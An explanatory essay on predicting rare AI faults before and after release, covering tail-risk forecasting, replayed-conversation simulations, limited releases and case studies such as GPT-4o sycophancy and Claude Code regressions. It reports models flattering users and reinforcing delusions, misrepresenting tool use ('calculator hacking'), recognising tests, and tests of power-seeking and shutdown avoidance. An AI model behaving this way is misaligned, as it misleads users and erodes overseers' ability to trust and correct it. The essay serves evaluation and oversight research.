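The main experiment covered ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each, the researchers had a helpful-only model write 100,000 queries asking how to make it. They measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both were to respond with one specific sentence of instructions. Because they had so many queries, they could forecast from a small set and check the forecast against a much larger one.

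The researchers used tests of 900 queries to forecast misuse at 90,000 queries, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In the broader experiment on the worst query, they used tests of 100, 500 and 1,000 queries to forecast deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error in that experiment was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. A developer could use such a forecast to tell a negligible risk from a serious one, but shouldn't rely on the exact number.

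A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The method, which fits a line to the highest scores, underestimated the worst query 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, did so 72% of the time. Most queries are harmless, so a curve fitted to all of them predicts the few harmful ones poorly.

A specific sentence is an artificial target, because a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers collected at least 100 full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether at least one query would produce the keyword more than half the time. Checking full answers is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it takes far more computing time.

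The method also worked for misbehaviour that no user asks for. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, such as instructions to act as a medical or sales assistant, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But a model that picks the right option on a questionnaire may still act differently on real tasks.

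Jones and colleagues expect the forecasts to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation, which seems optimistic. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses means extending the line through six tenfold increases, while the forecasts they checked covered at most three. In a test set of 1,000, the ten highest scores span a single tenfold range, from the top 1% to the top 0.1%. A small bend in the line beyond that range could change the forecast greatly, and nobody would know until the model was in use.

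Later work has tried to improve both the measurements and the forecasts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a more precise way to estimate the probability of a single rare event, which could supply better inputs for the line. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts of the worst unseen query, based on a random 30% of a set of 7,725. The set contained 309 harmful requests, each paraphrased 25 times, so most of the unseen queries will have been similar to queries in that 30%.

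*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) changes the model instead of the forecast. It trains a model so that its highest risk scores lie closer to the forecasting line. A model could become more predictable by becoming uniformly worse, so the training corrects a task's score only if the correction would also lower that task's risk.

### Tests built from real conversations

Jones and colleagues assume in all their forecasts that test queries and real queries come from the same mix. They hope that past queries will often be a good guide to future ones, but acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that people put more capable models to new uses.

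A fault can be rare for two different reasons. A model may answer a common question wrongly once in a million tries, or it may answer a rare question wrongly every time. If a model always gets a question in Tamil about children's paracetamol wrong, but the test leaves that question out, the testers could run every other question a million times without seeing the fault or a near miss that hinted at it.

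OpenAI has tried to get a more realistic mix by reusing its customers' conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off a past conversation after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write a new answer in place of the old model's. Another model grades the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to lying about the use of tools. The researchers use the share of bad answers to forecast the rate after release, then check the forecast by running the same grader on real traffic.

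OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When a category of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common with a new model, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

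Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged 5.1% of the replayed conversations, 5.4% of real traffic, and at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional test sets.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents the result as if it had done a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4's conversations using the same model, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, and without them the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

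This somewhat supports the assumption that future queries resemble past ones, because changes in what people asked caused less trouble than flaws in the software. But GPT-5.4 was an update to a product that people already used in settled ways, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence about models that can do something quite new.

The researchers had also registered a prediction that their simulation's forecasts would beat the crude forecast that every kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Overall, the results didn't support this. The simulation was closer in only 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in 8. A developer most needs to know about those categories with larger changes, but can't tell in advance which ones they will be.

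Even a million replayed conversations are few compared with real use. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a run of a million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that testing on realistic queries shows how common a behaviour is, but becomes imprecise for the rarest and most severe behaviours. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for this when calculating the rate. That could help with a rare mistake on a known kind of question, but not with a danger that no old conversation would trigger.

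The sample also left out ChatGPT Enterprise customers, products built through the API, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It would have included nothing from a hospital's triage assistant built through the API, where a fault could do more harm than in casual chat.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots, because what an agent does next depends on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an untested model act on live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools, using the original records and a copy of the code from the time. When a third model had to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulation was run without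 those records, the third model chose it only 11.6% of the time. The sessions came from OpenAI's own staff, so it isn't clear how well this would work for other people's agents.

Outsiders can run a weaker version of these tests. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT. By the rule of three, a sample of about 100,000 of these conversations gives a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs in 0.003% of answers. With a sample of that size, their forecasts were within a factor of roughly three on average, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the faults most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work. People chatting with a model in 2023 rarely asked it to do several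 hours of work.

### Limited release as a larger sample

A limited release avoids much of this trouble because real users ask the questions. It is also much larger than a test. Suppose a company's AI service is used a billion times a day, and 1% of those uses go to a new model for three days. In those 30 million uses, a one-in-a-million fault should occur about 30 times. If no failures occurred, the upper limit on the failure rate, by the rule of three, would be one in ten million, which would still allow up to 100 failures a day after full release.

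The 30 failures help the developer only if somebody recognises them. In testing, a grader looks at every answer, whereas in a limited release most answers go to people who have no reason to check them. If users recognise and report one failure in 100, the developer can expect 0.3 reports from those three days and has a 74% chance of receiving none. It might then widen the release even though the fault had occurred 30 times. Even a clear response from users can mislead, as when users in OpenAI's small trial seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

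Releasing a model to a larger share of users can't make up for a short trial. Someone who gradually comes to rely on a chatbot instead of friends may show no sign of it for months. Three days of use by every customer would reveal less about this reliance than three months of use by a few thousand people whom researchers interviewed during that time.

Early users may also differ from later ones. If a company starts with paying customers in the United States, 30 million uses may include hardly any parents asking about medicine in Tamil. If it starts with volunteers who enjoy trying new software, it will hear more from people who know how to work around a fault. Picking users at random would help, but a company that fears misuse has good reason to pick people it trusts, who are the least likely to misuse the model.

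A limited release can also harm the people in it. Thirty users get the faulty answer before anyone fixes it, which may be acceptable if the answer is a broken spreadsheet formula, but much less so if it is the wrong dose for a child. If the model helps someone make a biological weapon, a single success could be too many. Limited release therefore best suits faults whose first few cases do little harm, and a developer has to judge which faults those are before it has the data.

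### Three restricted releases

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, which began in February 2019, is an early example. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the model to write fake news or impersonate others, so it released the smallest version first, with 124 million weights, and worked up to the full 1.5 billion. Between the first and last releases, four research organisations studied misuse, bias and people's ability to recognise the model's writing.

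OpenAI limited which sizes of the model it released, but anyone could download the released versions. The company was therefore using evidence about smaller models to make decisions about larger ones. This is riskier than using evidence from a few users of a model to predict what will happen when many people use the same model, because a large model may be able to do things that a small one can't do at all.

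Staff also watched public forums for signs of misuse. They found some discussion of it, but this had declined by May, and most of the people involved didn't understand the technology well enough to carry it out. Staff cautioned that these findings couldn't rule out use by governments or skilled criminals, who don't plan their operations on public forums. Meanwhile, outside researchers had reproduced the model, and one group published its version. Waiting longer would have added less and less safety, since determined people could get a similar model elsewhere.

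In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic restricted the release to give defenders a chance to find those flaws before attackers had a comparable tool, rather than to sample ordinary use.

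The limited release tested the model on a narrow sample of users. Security specialists working on their own software would have no reason to ask about children's medicine, and few of them would try to misuse the model. Anthropic ran its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding ways around its safeguards, on models that were already generally available. The company also reported finding oversights late in its own evaluation that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities, and it wasn't confident that it had found all such problems.

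Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that it has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor that went to the restricted group, but different safeguards. These pass riskier requests about hacking or biology to a less capable model. Anthropic expected them to catch some harmless requests at first, and planned to reduce these mistakes through testing after launch. The public launch was the first large test for such mistakes, because partners using Mythos Preview for security work could have told Anthropic little about how often they would affect a biology teacher or a student.

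OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to get the model "in the coming days". OpenAI restricted the most advanced cybersecurity functions for longer, limiting them to a small group of testers, with access for more defenders to follow.

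A few days is enough to catch a frequent fault that those organisations recognise, but not harms that build up slowly. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the number of uses the company expected from the first group, so outsiders can't work out how rare a fault the restricted period could have caught. The longer restriction on cybersecurity is easier to defend because it keeps the most dangerous ability away from most attackers whether or not the first users find anything wrong.

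In all three cases, the developer chose who got early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes giving that choice to a neutral third party, such as a "staged release board". Such a board could bring in users the developer wouldn't have thought of, including a few Tamil-speaking pharmacists. Early users could also publish unflattering results more easily, because the developer could no longer punish them by leaving them out of the next release.

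## Which faults come to light only when people use a model?

In 2025 and 2026, users exposed several serious faults that developers' tests had missed. The tests failed for different reasons. Sometimes nobody had measured the behaviour, and sometimes the fault arose in the software around the model. Other faults appeared only in certain settings or built up over weeks, and in a few cases the developer's figures were wrong. Whether a better test would have helped depends on why the original one failed.

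Developers wrote most of the detailed accounts, which cover only faults that somebody eventually noticed. These accounts can show how users find faults, but not what share of faults users find.

### Nobody measured it

OpenAI began rolling out its update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users were soon posting ChatGPT's stranger answers online, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists several. ChatGPT praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick. When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied that it was proud of them. Another user reported that after an hour of conversation the model insisted that the user was a messenger from God.

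OpenAI monitored users' feedback and its own usage data over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It had withdrawn the update by Tuesday 29 April.

OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before release. It tested the update on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Experienced staff talked to it at length, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations mainly tested whether a malicious user could get harmful help, but also covered answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. Finally, OpenAI looked at ratings, preferences and patterns of use in the small trial with ordinary users.

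None of these checks measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not part of the release process. Some expert testers were more worried about a change in the model's tone, but they had only a hunch, and OpenAI gave more weight to the good scores and the successful user trial.

The trial was a particularly poor check on this fault because it measured success partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used to train the update. A model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well. Adding a reward based on these ratings had also weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thinks changes to memory and training data may have contributed too, although each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

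Users liked the model in the trial but objected to it a few days later, probably because they were judging different things. In the trial, each person rated answers written for them, and OpenAI looked at the totals. One alarming reply to someone in a crisis hardly changes a total. After release, people could post the worst replies where others would see them, including people the model wasn't flattering at the time.

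Supporters of early release can fairly point out that the public exposed in about three days a fault that OpenAI's whole process had missed, and that the company could still undo it. But a trial with users had also persuaded OpenAI to overrule its testers. Users can be good at spotting a model's faults even when their preferences are a poor guide to whether to release it.

A better test would probably have caught this model's sycophancy. Georgetown Law points to public sets of questions for measuring sycophancy, and OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited flattery. Those questions might not have flagged this version, though, since agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion differs from applauding a dangerous decision. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release checks and has promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. By the end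 of July 2025, it had not published the technical details of its fix or arranged for outsiders to verify it.

### It arose outside the model

A hosted model's answers can get worse while its weights stay the same, because the provider keeps changing the servers, settings and instructions around it. Twice between August 2025 and April 2026, customers complained for weeks about Anthropic's Claude models before the company found the causes.

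Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the first episode to three bugs. On 5 August, one bug began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A user's next message was likely to go to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong.

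The other two bugs began in the last week of August. One was a wrong setting that occasionally gave a high probability to words that didn't belong, so a Thai greeting might appear in an English answer. The other affected how the software picks the next word from among the most probable ones. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find those words, and under some conditions it dropped the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The same request could then succeed once and fail the next time, and the bug behaved differently when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

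Users began reporting worse answers in early August. Anthropic started investigating in late August and deployed its first fixes between 2 and 4 September.

The routing error was fairly common even at the start. By the rule of three, a random sample of about 375 Sonnet 4 requests would have had a 95% chance of including an affected one. But Anthropic was not running its quality evaluations continuously on the live system. Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a misrouted request could still produce an answer that passed.

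Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't look at the exchanges that had gone wrong. Relaxing those limits would help engineers find bugs, but it would also reduce privacy for every user whose conversations were fine. The complaints that engineers could see described different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change made that day.

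Anthropic promised to use more sensitive evaluations, run them on the live system too, and improve its tools for following up users' reports. Six months later, Claude Code users were complaining again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again attributes the problems to three separate changes.

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default amount of reasoning because long pauses were making the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, a bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt limiting the text between tool uses to 25 words, which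 it removed four days later.

The reduction in reasoning was a misjudgement, although Anthropic had measured its effect in tests. Results were slightly worse on most tasks and waits were much shorter, which the company thought was a good trade. Many customers disagreed. Developers can use benchmarks to measure both quality and speed, but not to find out which one customers care about more.

The clearing bug was a programming error that got past human and automated code reviews, several layers of software tests, and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in stale sessions. Some staff were using a different version from the one customers had, and two unrelated experiments hid the bug when engineers tried to reproduce it. The engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. The word limit had also passed several weeks of internal testing. A 3% drop in performance showed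 up only in one of the broader evaluations that Anthropic ran during the investigation.

Some of these checks would have worked if they had been stronger. When Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the related code it needed for context, the model found the clearing bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March and published its explanation about seven weeks later, on 23 April. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some customers said they felt "gaslit".

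Anthropic had a lot of conflicting evidence to sort through. On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chip maker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 of her Claude Code session files. It showed the model doing less research before it edited code. VentureBeat reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, thanked her but disputed her main conclusion, which linked the decline to a February change. Cherny said the change only hid the model's reasoning. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, the symptoms she described closely match the causes Anthropic eventually found. She seems to have noticed a real problem but misidentified its cause.

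A more widely shared claim had much weaker support. On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark for made-up answers, announced that the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the earlier test had six tasks and the later one had 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score fell by only about two points. According to Anthropic, none of the three faults was active on 12 April, because it had already fixed two of them and introduced the third four days later.

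By coincidence, an Anthropic employee announced on 26 March, the day the clearing bug shipped, that customers would reach their usage limits sooner during busy hours. Anthropic now believes that the bug also made people reach their limits sooner, so customers whose allowance suddenly ran out may have mistakenly attributed this to the announced change.

Outsiders also couldn't establish how bad the decline was. Dave Kennedy, chief executive of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. The only figure in Anthropic's account is the 3% drop from the word limit. The two figures measure different things, so they could both be correct.

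The complaints were noisy, but Anthropic says users enabled it to find and fix the problems by sending feedback through the tool or posting examples that engineers could reproduce. The day after the announcement, Willison (2026) noted that the complaints had real causes, although the models themselves were not to blame.

Testing these models before release could not have caught the faults, because each one began with a change Anthropic made later. That is a strong reason to keep watching a model after release, but it does much less to justify skipping tests, since Anthropic could have tested each change more thoroughly before shipping it. The company reached the same conclusion and now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, have more staff use the public version, and gradually roll out changes that might make the model less capable.

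### It depends on the setting

A model may do well where its developer tested it and badly elsewhere. The clearest documented case involves a system much simpler than a chatbot. It gives each hospital patient a score for the risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic medical records, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

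In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on data from 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. The model's AUC was 0.63, while guessing would give 0.5. Epic's fact sheet had indicated 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. At the alert setting the researchers examined, the model missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

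University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports one researcher's view that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The team also left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. This probably made a large difference, because the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. A model can look accurate on old records by flagging patients whose doctors are already treating them for sepsis, but those doctors don't need the alert.

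Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from outside studies ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. According to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

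In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and got AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. It performed better than the old version at every site. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff would have to set the alert at a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that used another's threshold could therefore miss many patients or send its nurses too many alerts. Even with a threshold chosen for each site, at least 74% of the patients the model flagged there did not have sepsis.

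Hospitals can look for these problems after a model's release but before patients depend on it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's model for over five months at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group based in Boston. The model scored patients in nearly 200,000 encounters, but clinicians never saw the scores. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis the researchers applied.

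No developer can try a model in every hospital, so somebody has to do local tests of this kind. They are easier for a sepsis model than for a chatbot, because a hospital can check its records later to see who developed sepsis. The tests also require patient data, statisticians and time, which a large hospital group has but a parent using a chatbot at home does not.

### It builds up over time

Some harm comes from a long series of conversations in which no single answer would look alarming enough to explain it. Georgetown Law summarises several cases from a 2025 New York Times investigation. In one, a man came to suspect that he was living in a false reality. ChatGPT told him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and take more ketamine. It also told him that he could jump off a 19-storey building and fly if he believed hard enough. In another, a man diagnosed with bipolar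 disorder and schizophrenia formed a romantic relationship with the chatbot. His behaviour became erratic, and he died after charging at police officers with a knife.

These cases are good evidence that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion over many exchanges, but poor evidence of how often this happens, because journalists hear about the worst outcomes. We also can't tell from them how much the chatbot contributed to any one outcome, since some of these people might have become ill without it. OpenAI's withdrawal of the April update can't have removed the problem entirely, because Georgetown Law notes that sycophancy was common across the industry before the update and continued afterwards.

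In a four-week randomised trial of nearly 1,000 people, published in 2025 by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, participants who used ChatGPT more each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but did not control how much people used it, so lonely people may just have talked to it more. Four weeks is also short compared with the months over which a person might come to rely on a chatbot.

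OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update help explain why ordinary tests miss this kind of harm. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It later added that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. A tester who starts a fresh conversation for each question would never see that effect. OpenAI had also been slow to recognise how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier.

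Testers could catch part of the problem before release by having another model play a distressed user for several hundred turns and checking whether the chatbot's replies get worse as the conversation goes on. This would show how the chatbot responds, but not how hearing those responses every night affects someone's sleep, friendships or willingness to take medication. Finding that out requires studying real people over time, and a developer is unlikely to delay a model's release for a year to do so.

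### The developer's claim does not hold

A model that falls short of its developer's claims has a fault even if it harms nobody, because people choose models based on those claims. Epic's model, for example, fell short of the company's figures. The Michigan researchers, quoted by Fierce Healthcare, complained that the spread of commercial prediction models had created an "underbelly" of confidential performance documents that no outsider had reviewed.

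In September 2024 Matt Shumer, the head of the writing-software company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, calling it the world's best open-weight model. Within days, outsiders who downloaded the weights and ran the same kinds of test got much lower scores than Shumer had reported. He first blamed a faulty upload. A collaborator later attributed part of the gap to a bug in the code that scored the model's answers.

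In April 2025, Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ranked version was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation and that people could not download. Meta had disclosed the tuning, but not prominently. Users soon noticed that the public version wrote quite differently, and it came 32nd when LMArena ranked it. As with OpenAI's user trial, the episode shows that a model can be tuned to win votes without becoming more useful.

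Outsiders can do this kind of check well because the developer has made a specific claim, and anyone with the model and the test can try to repeat the result. How fast they can do it depends largely on access. Outsiders challenged the claims about the two downloadable models within days, while the Michigan study of Epic's model needed the records of thousands of patients and appeared about three years after the model's release. Outsiders also make errors, as BridgeMind did when it compared six tasks with 30, so their results need checking too.

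### Which of these could a test have caught?

Anthropic's faults arose after release, so earlier testing could not have found them, and it could have given only partial warning of harm that takes months to develop. The other cases give less reason to rely on users. A sycophancy test would probably have stopped the GPT-4o update, and an independent evaluator with the public version of Llama 4 could have corrected Meta's ranking before anyone relied on it. Epic could have used a clinical definition of sepsis from the start, though only local trials would have shown how much the results varied between hospitals.

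Users were still essential in several of these cases, because their complaints prompted someone to write the better test. Times in the table run from the release of the model or change unless stated otherwise.

| Fault | Why earlier tests missed it | Who noticed | How long it took | Could an earlier test have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o, 2025 | Nobody measured it, and the user trial rewarded it | Some expert testers had a hunch; users and OpenAI's monitoring then exposed it | About three days | Probably, with a test for sycophancy |
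| Claude infrastructure bugs, 2025 | They arose after the model's release, and evaluations were too noisy to detect them | Users | About a month from first complaints to first repairs | Not before the model's release, but better tests of each later change might have |
| Claude Code regressions, 2026 | They came from product changes, and staff often used different versions from customers | Users | About seven weeks from the start of the investigation to a public explanation | Not before the model's release, but broader tests of each later change might have |
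| Poor predictions by Epic's sepsis model | Epic used different patients and a different definition of sepsis | Hospital researchers | About three years to publication | Partly, through a clinical definition and silent trials in each hospital |
| Harm in long conversations | Tests were short and often began afresh | Users and journalists | Unclear, because the harm has no definite start | Partly, through long simulated conversations |
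| Inflated claims for Reflection 70B and Llama 4 | The developer's scores came from faulty testing or from a different version | Outside testers and users | Days | Yes, if an independent evaluator had tested the public version |

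## Which faults do users miss, however many they are?

The best-known argument for relying on users comes from open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change. In *Release Early, Release Often*, the programmer Eric Raymond argued that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He was trying to explain why Linux, an operating system built by a loosely organized group of contributors, had so few bugs. Linus Torvalds, who led the project, sometimes released a new version of its core more than once a day. Raymond came to believe that people found the bugs so fast because of these constant releases. He had once thought this a bad policy for large programs, because early versions are full of bugs and wear out users' patience.

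Raymond's longer version is that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. Torvalds said that these are often different people, and that finding the problem is harder than fixing it. More users help because each one uses the program slightly differently and brings different knowledge. A bug that baffles the developers may be easy for a stranger with the right skills. Raymond's evidence was Linux itself, which he argued should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs if he was wrong.

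The argument holds only if many people look in different places, recognise faults and report them. Raymond had good reason to assume this about Linux, because its contributors had chosen to take part, had learned how the software worked and had tried to repair what went wrong. Torvalds also limited the risk by letting cautious users stay on a version marked "stable" while others tried the newest one.

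### Are many people looking?

Most open-source projects never attract many people. The blog post *do many eyes make all bugs shallow* (2009) cites a study of about 160,000 projects on the software-hosting site SourceForge. A quarter had only one person involved, counting active users as well as developers, and another tenth had two or three.

Software that millions of people depend on can also go unexamined. OpenSSL, a code library that websites use to encrypt their connections, added a feature called Heartbeat in a March 2012 release. Heartbeat lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send almost nothing, claim to have sent about 64,000 characters, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory,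 possibly including passwords and secret keys.

Neel Mehta, who worked on security at Google, found the Heartbleed bug on 21 March 2014, two years and a week after its release. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimates that the bug had exposed 24% to 55% of popular websites with encrypted connections.

Hardly anyone was paid to look for faults in OpenSSL. Steve Marquess, president of the foundation that handled its money, told LinuxInsider that the developers were mostly part-time volunteers and that donations in a typical year came to less than $2,000. ACM Queue calculated that this would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time for more than half a million lines of code. It also described the project's bug tracker as "write-only", meaning people could file reports but not expect anyone to read them. According to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more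 support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*, the project had one full-time employee, but Marquess thought it needed half a dozen.

Durumeric and colleagues think that a code review would probably have caught the mistake, though one of OpenSSL's four core developers had reviewed the change before adding it and missed the problem. But Codenomicon, a security firm, independently found the bug 12 days after Mehta did. Two teams would be unlikely to find a deep bug within a fortnight of each other, so it was probably shallow in Raymond's sense for any skilled person who examined that part of the code. The project received money after the scandal, and by the end of 2016 it had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Heartbleed is strong evidence that widely used code isn't necessarily widely inspected, but much weaker evidence against the idea that inspection works.

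Repairs were also uneven. All but five of the 100 most popular sites were safe within a day of the announcement, but 3% of sites with encrypted connections were still vulnerable almost two months later, despite worldwide publicity. Three weeks after the announcement, the researchers emailed half of the contacts responsible for the remaining vulnerable machines. Eight days later, 39.5% of those contacts had begun repairs, compared with 26.8% of those not yet emailed.

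### What a larger crowd finds

In a software engineering book that the same blog post summarises, Robert Glass called Raymond's slogan, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", a myth. He argued that having more people look for a deep bug doesn't make it shallow, that reviewers beyond the first three or four add little, and that nobody has shown that open-source software has fewer bugs than other software.

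Raymond had partly answered the point about depth. He accepted that more testers may not make the worst bug any simpler, and claimed only that with more testers, someone is more likely to have the skills to solve it. The finding about reviewers is more damaging, but it concerns members of a team who read the same code. People who use a program for different purposes may keep finding new bugs for longer.

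In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 bug bounty programmes, which reward people for reporting security flaws. The number of flaws found grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had slightly more than twice as many discoveries. There was no sign that the researchers were running out of flaws to find.

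By the study's formula, an individual researcher was about 70 times less likely to find a tenth flaw in the same programme than a first. Rewards rose for later flaws, but not enough to make up for the difficulty, so researchers had good reason to switch to another programme. Across all the programmes, the rate of discovery ten weeks after launch was about 40% of the rate after one week. Each new programme launched in a given month was associated with roughly one fewer report to each existing programme. If people who test AI models behave the same way, they will concentrate on the newest model and neglect older ones that the public still uses.

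Maillart and colleagues can't show that adding researchers caused the extra discoveries. A famous company attracts more researchers, but it may also have more software to attack. The researchers were also skilled, and they were looking for flaws because they would be paid for finding them. Their success is little evidence of what would happen if a company added the same number of ordinary customers.

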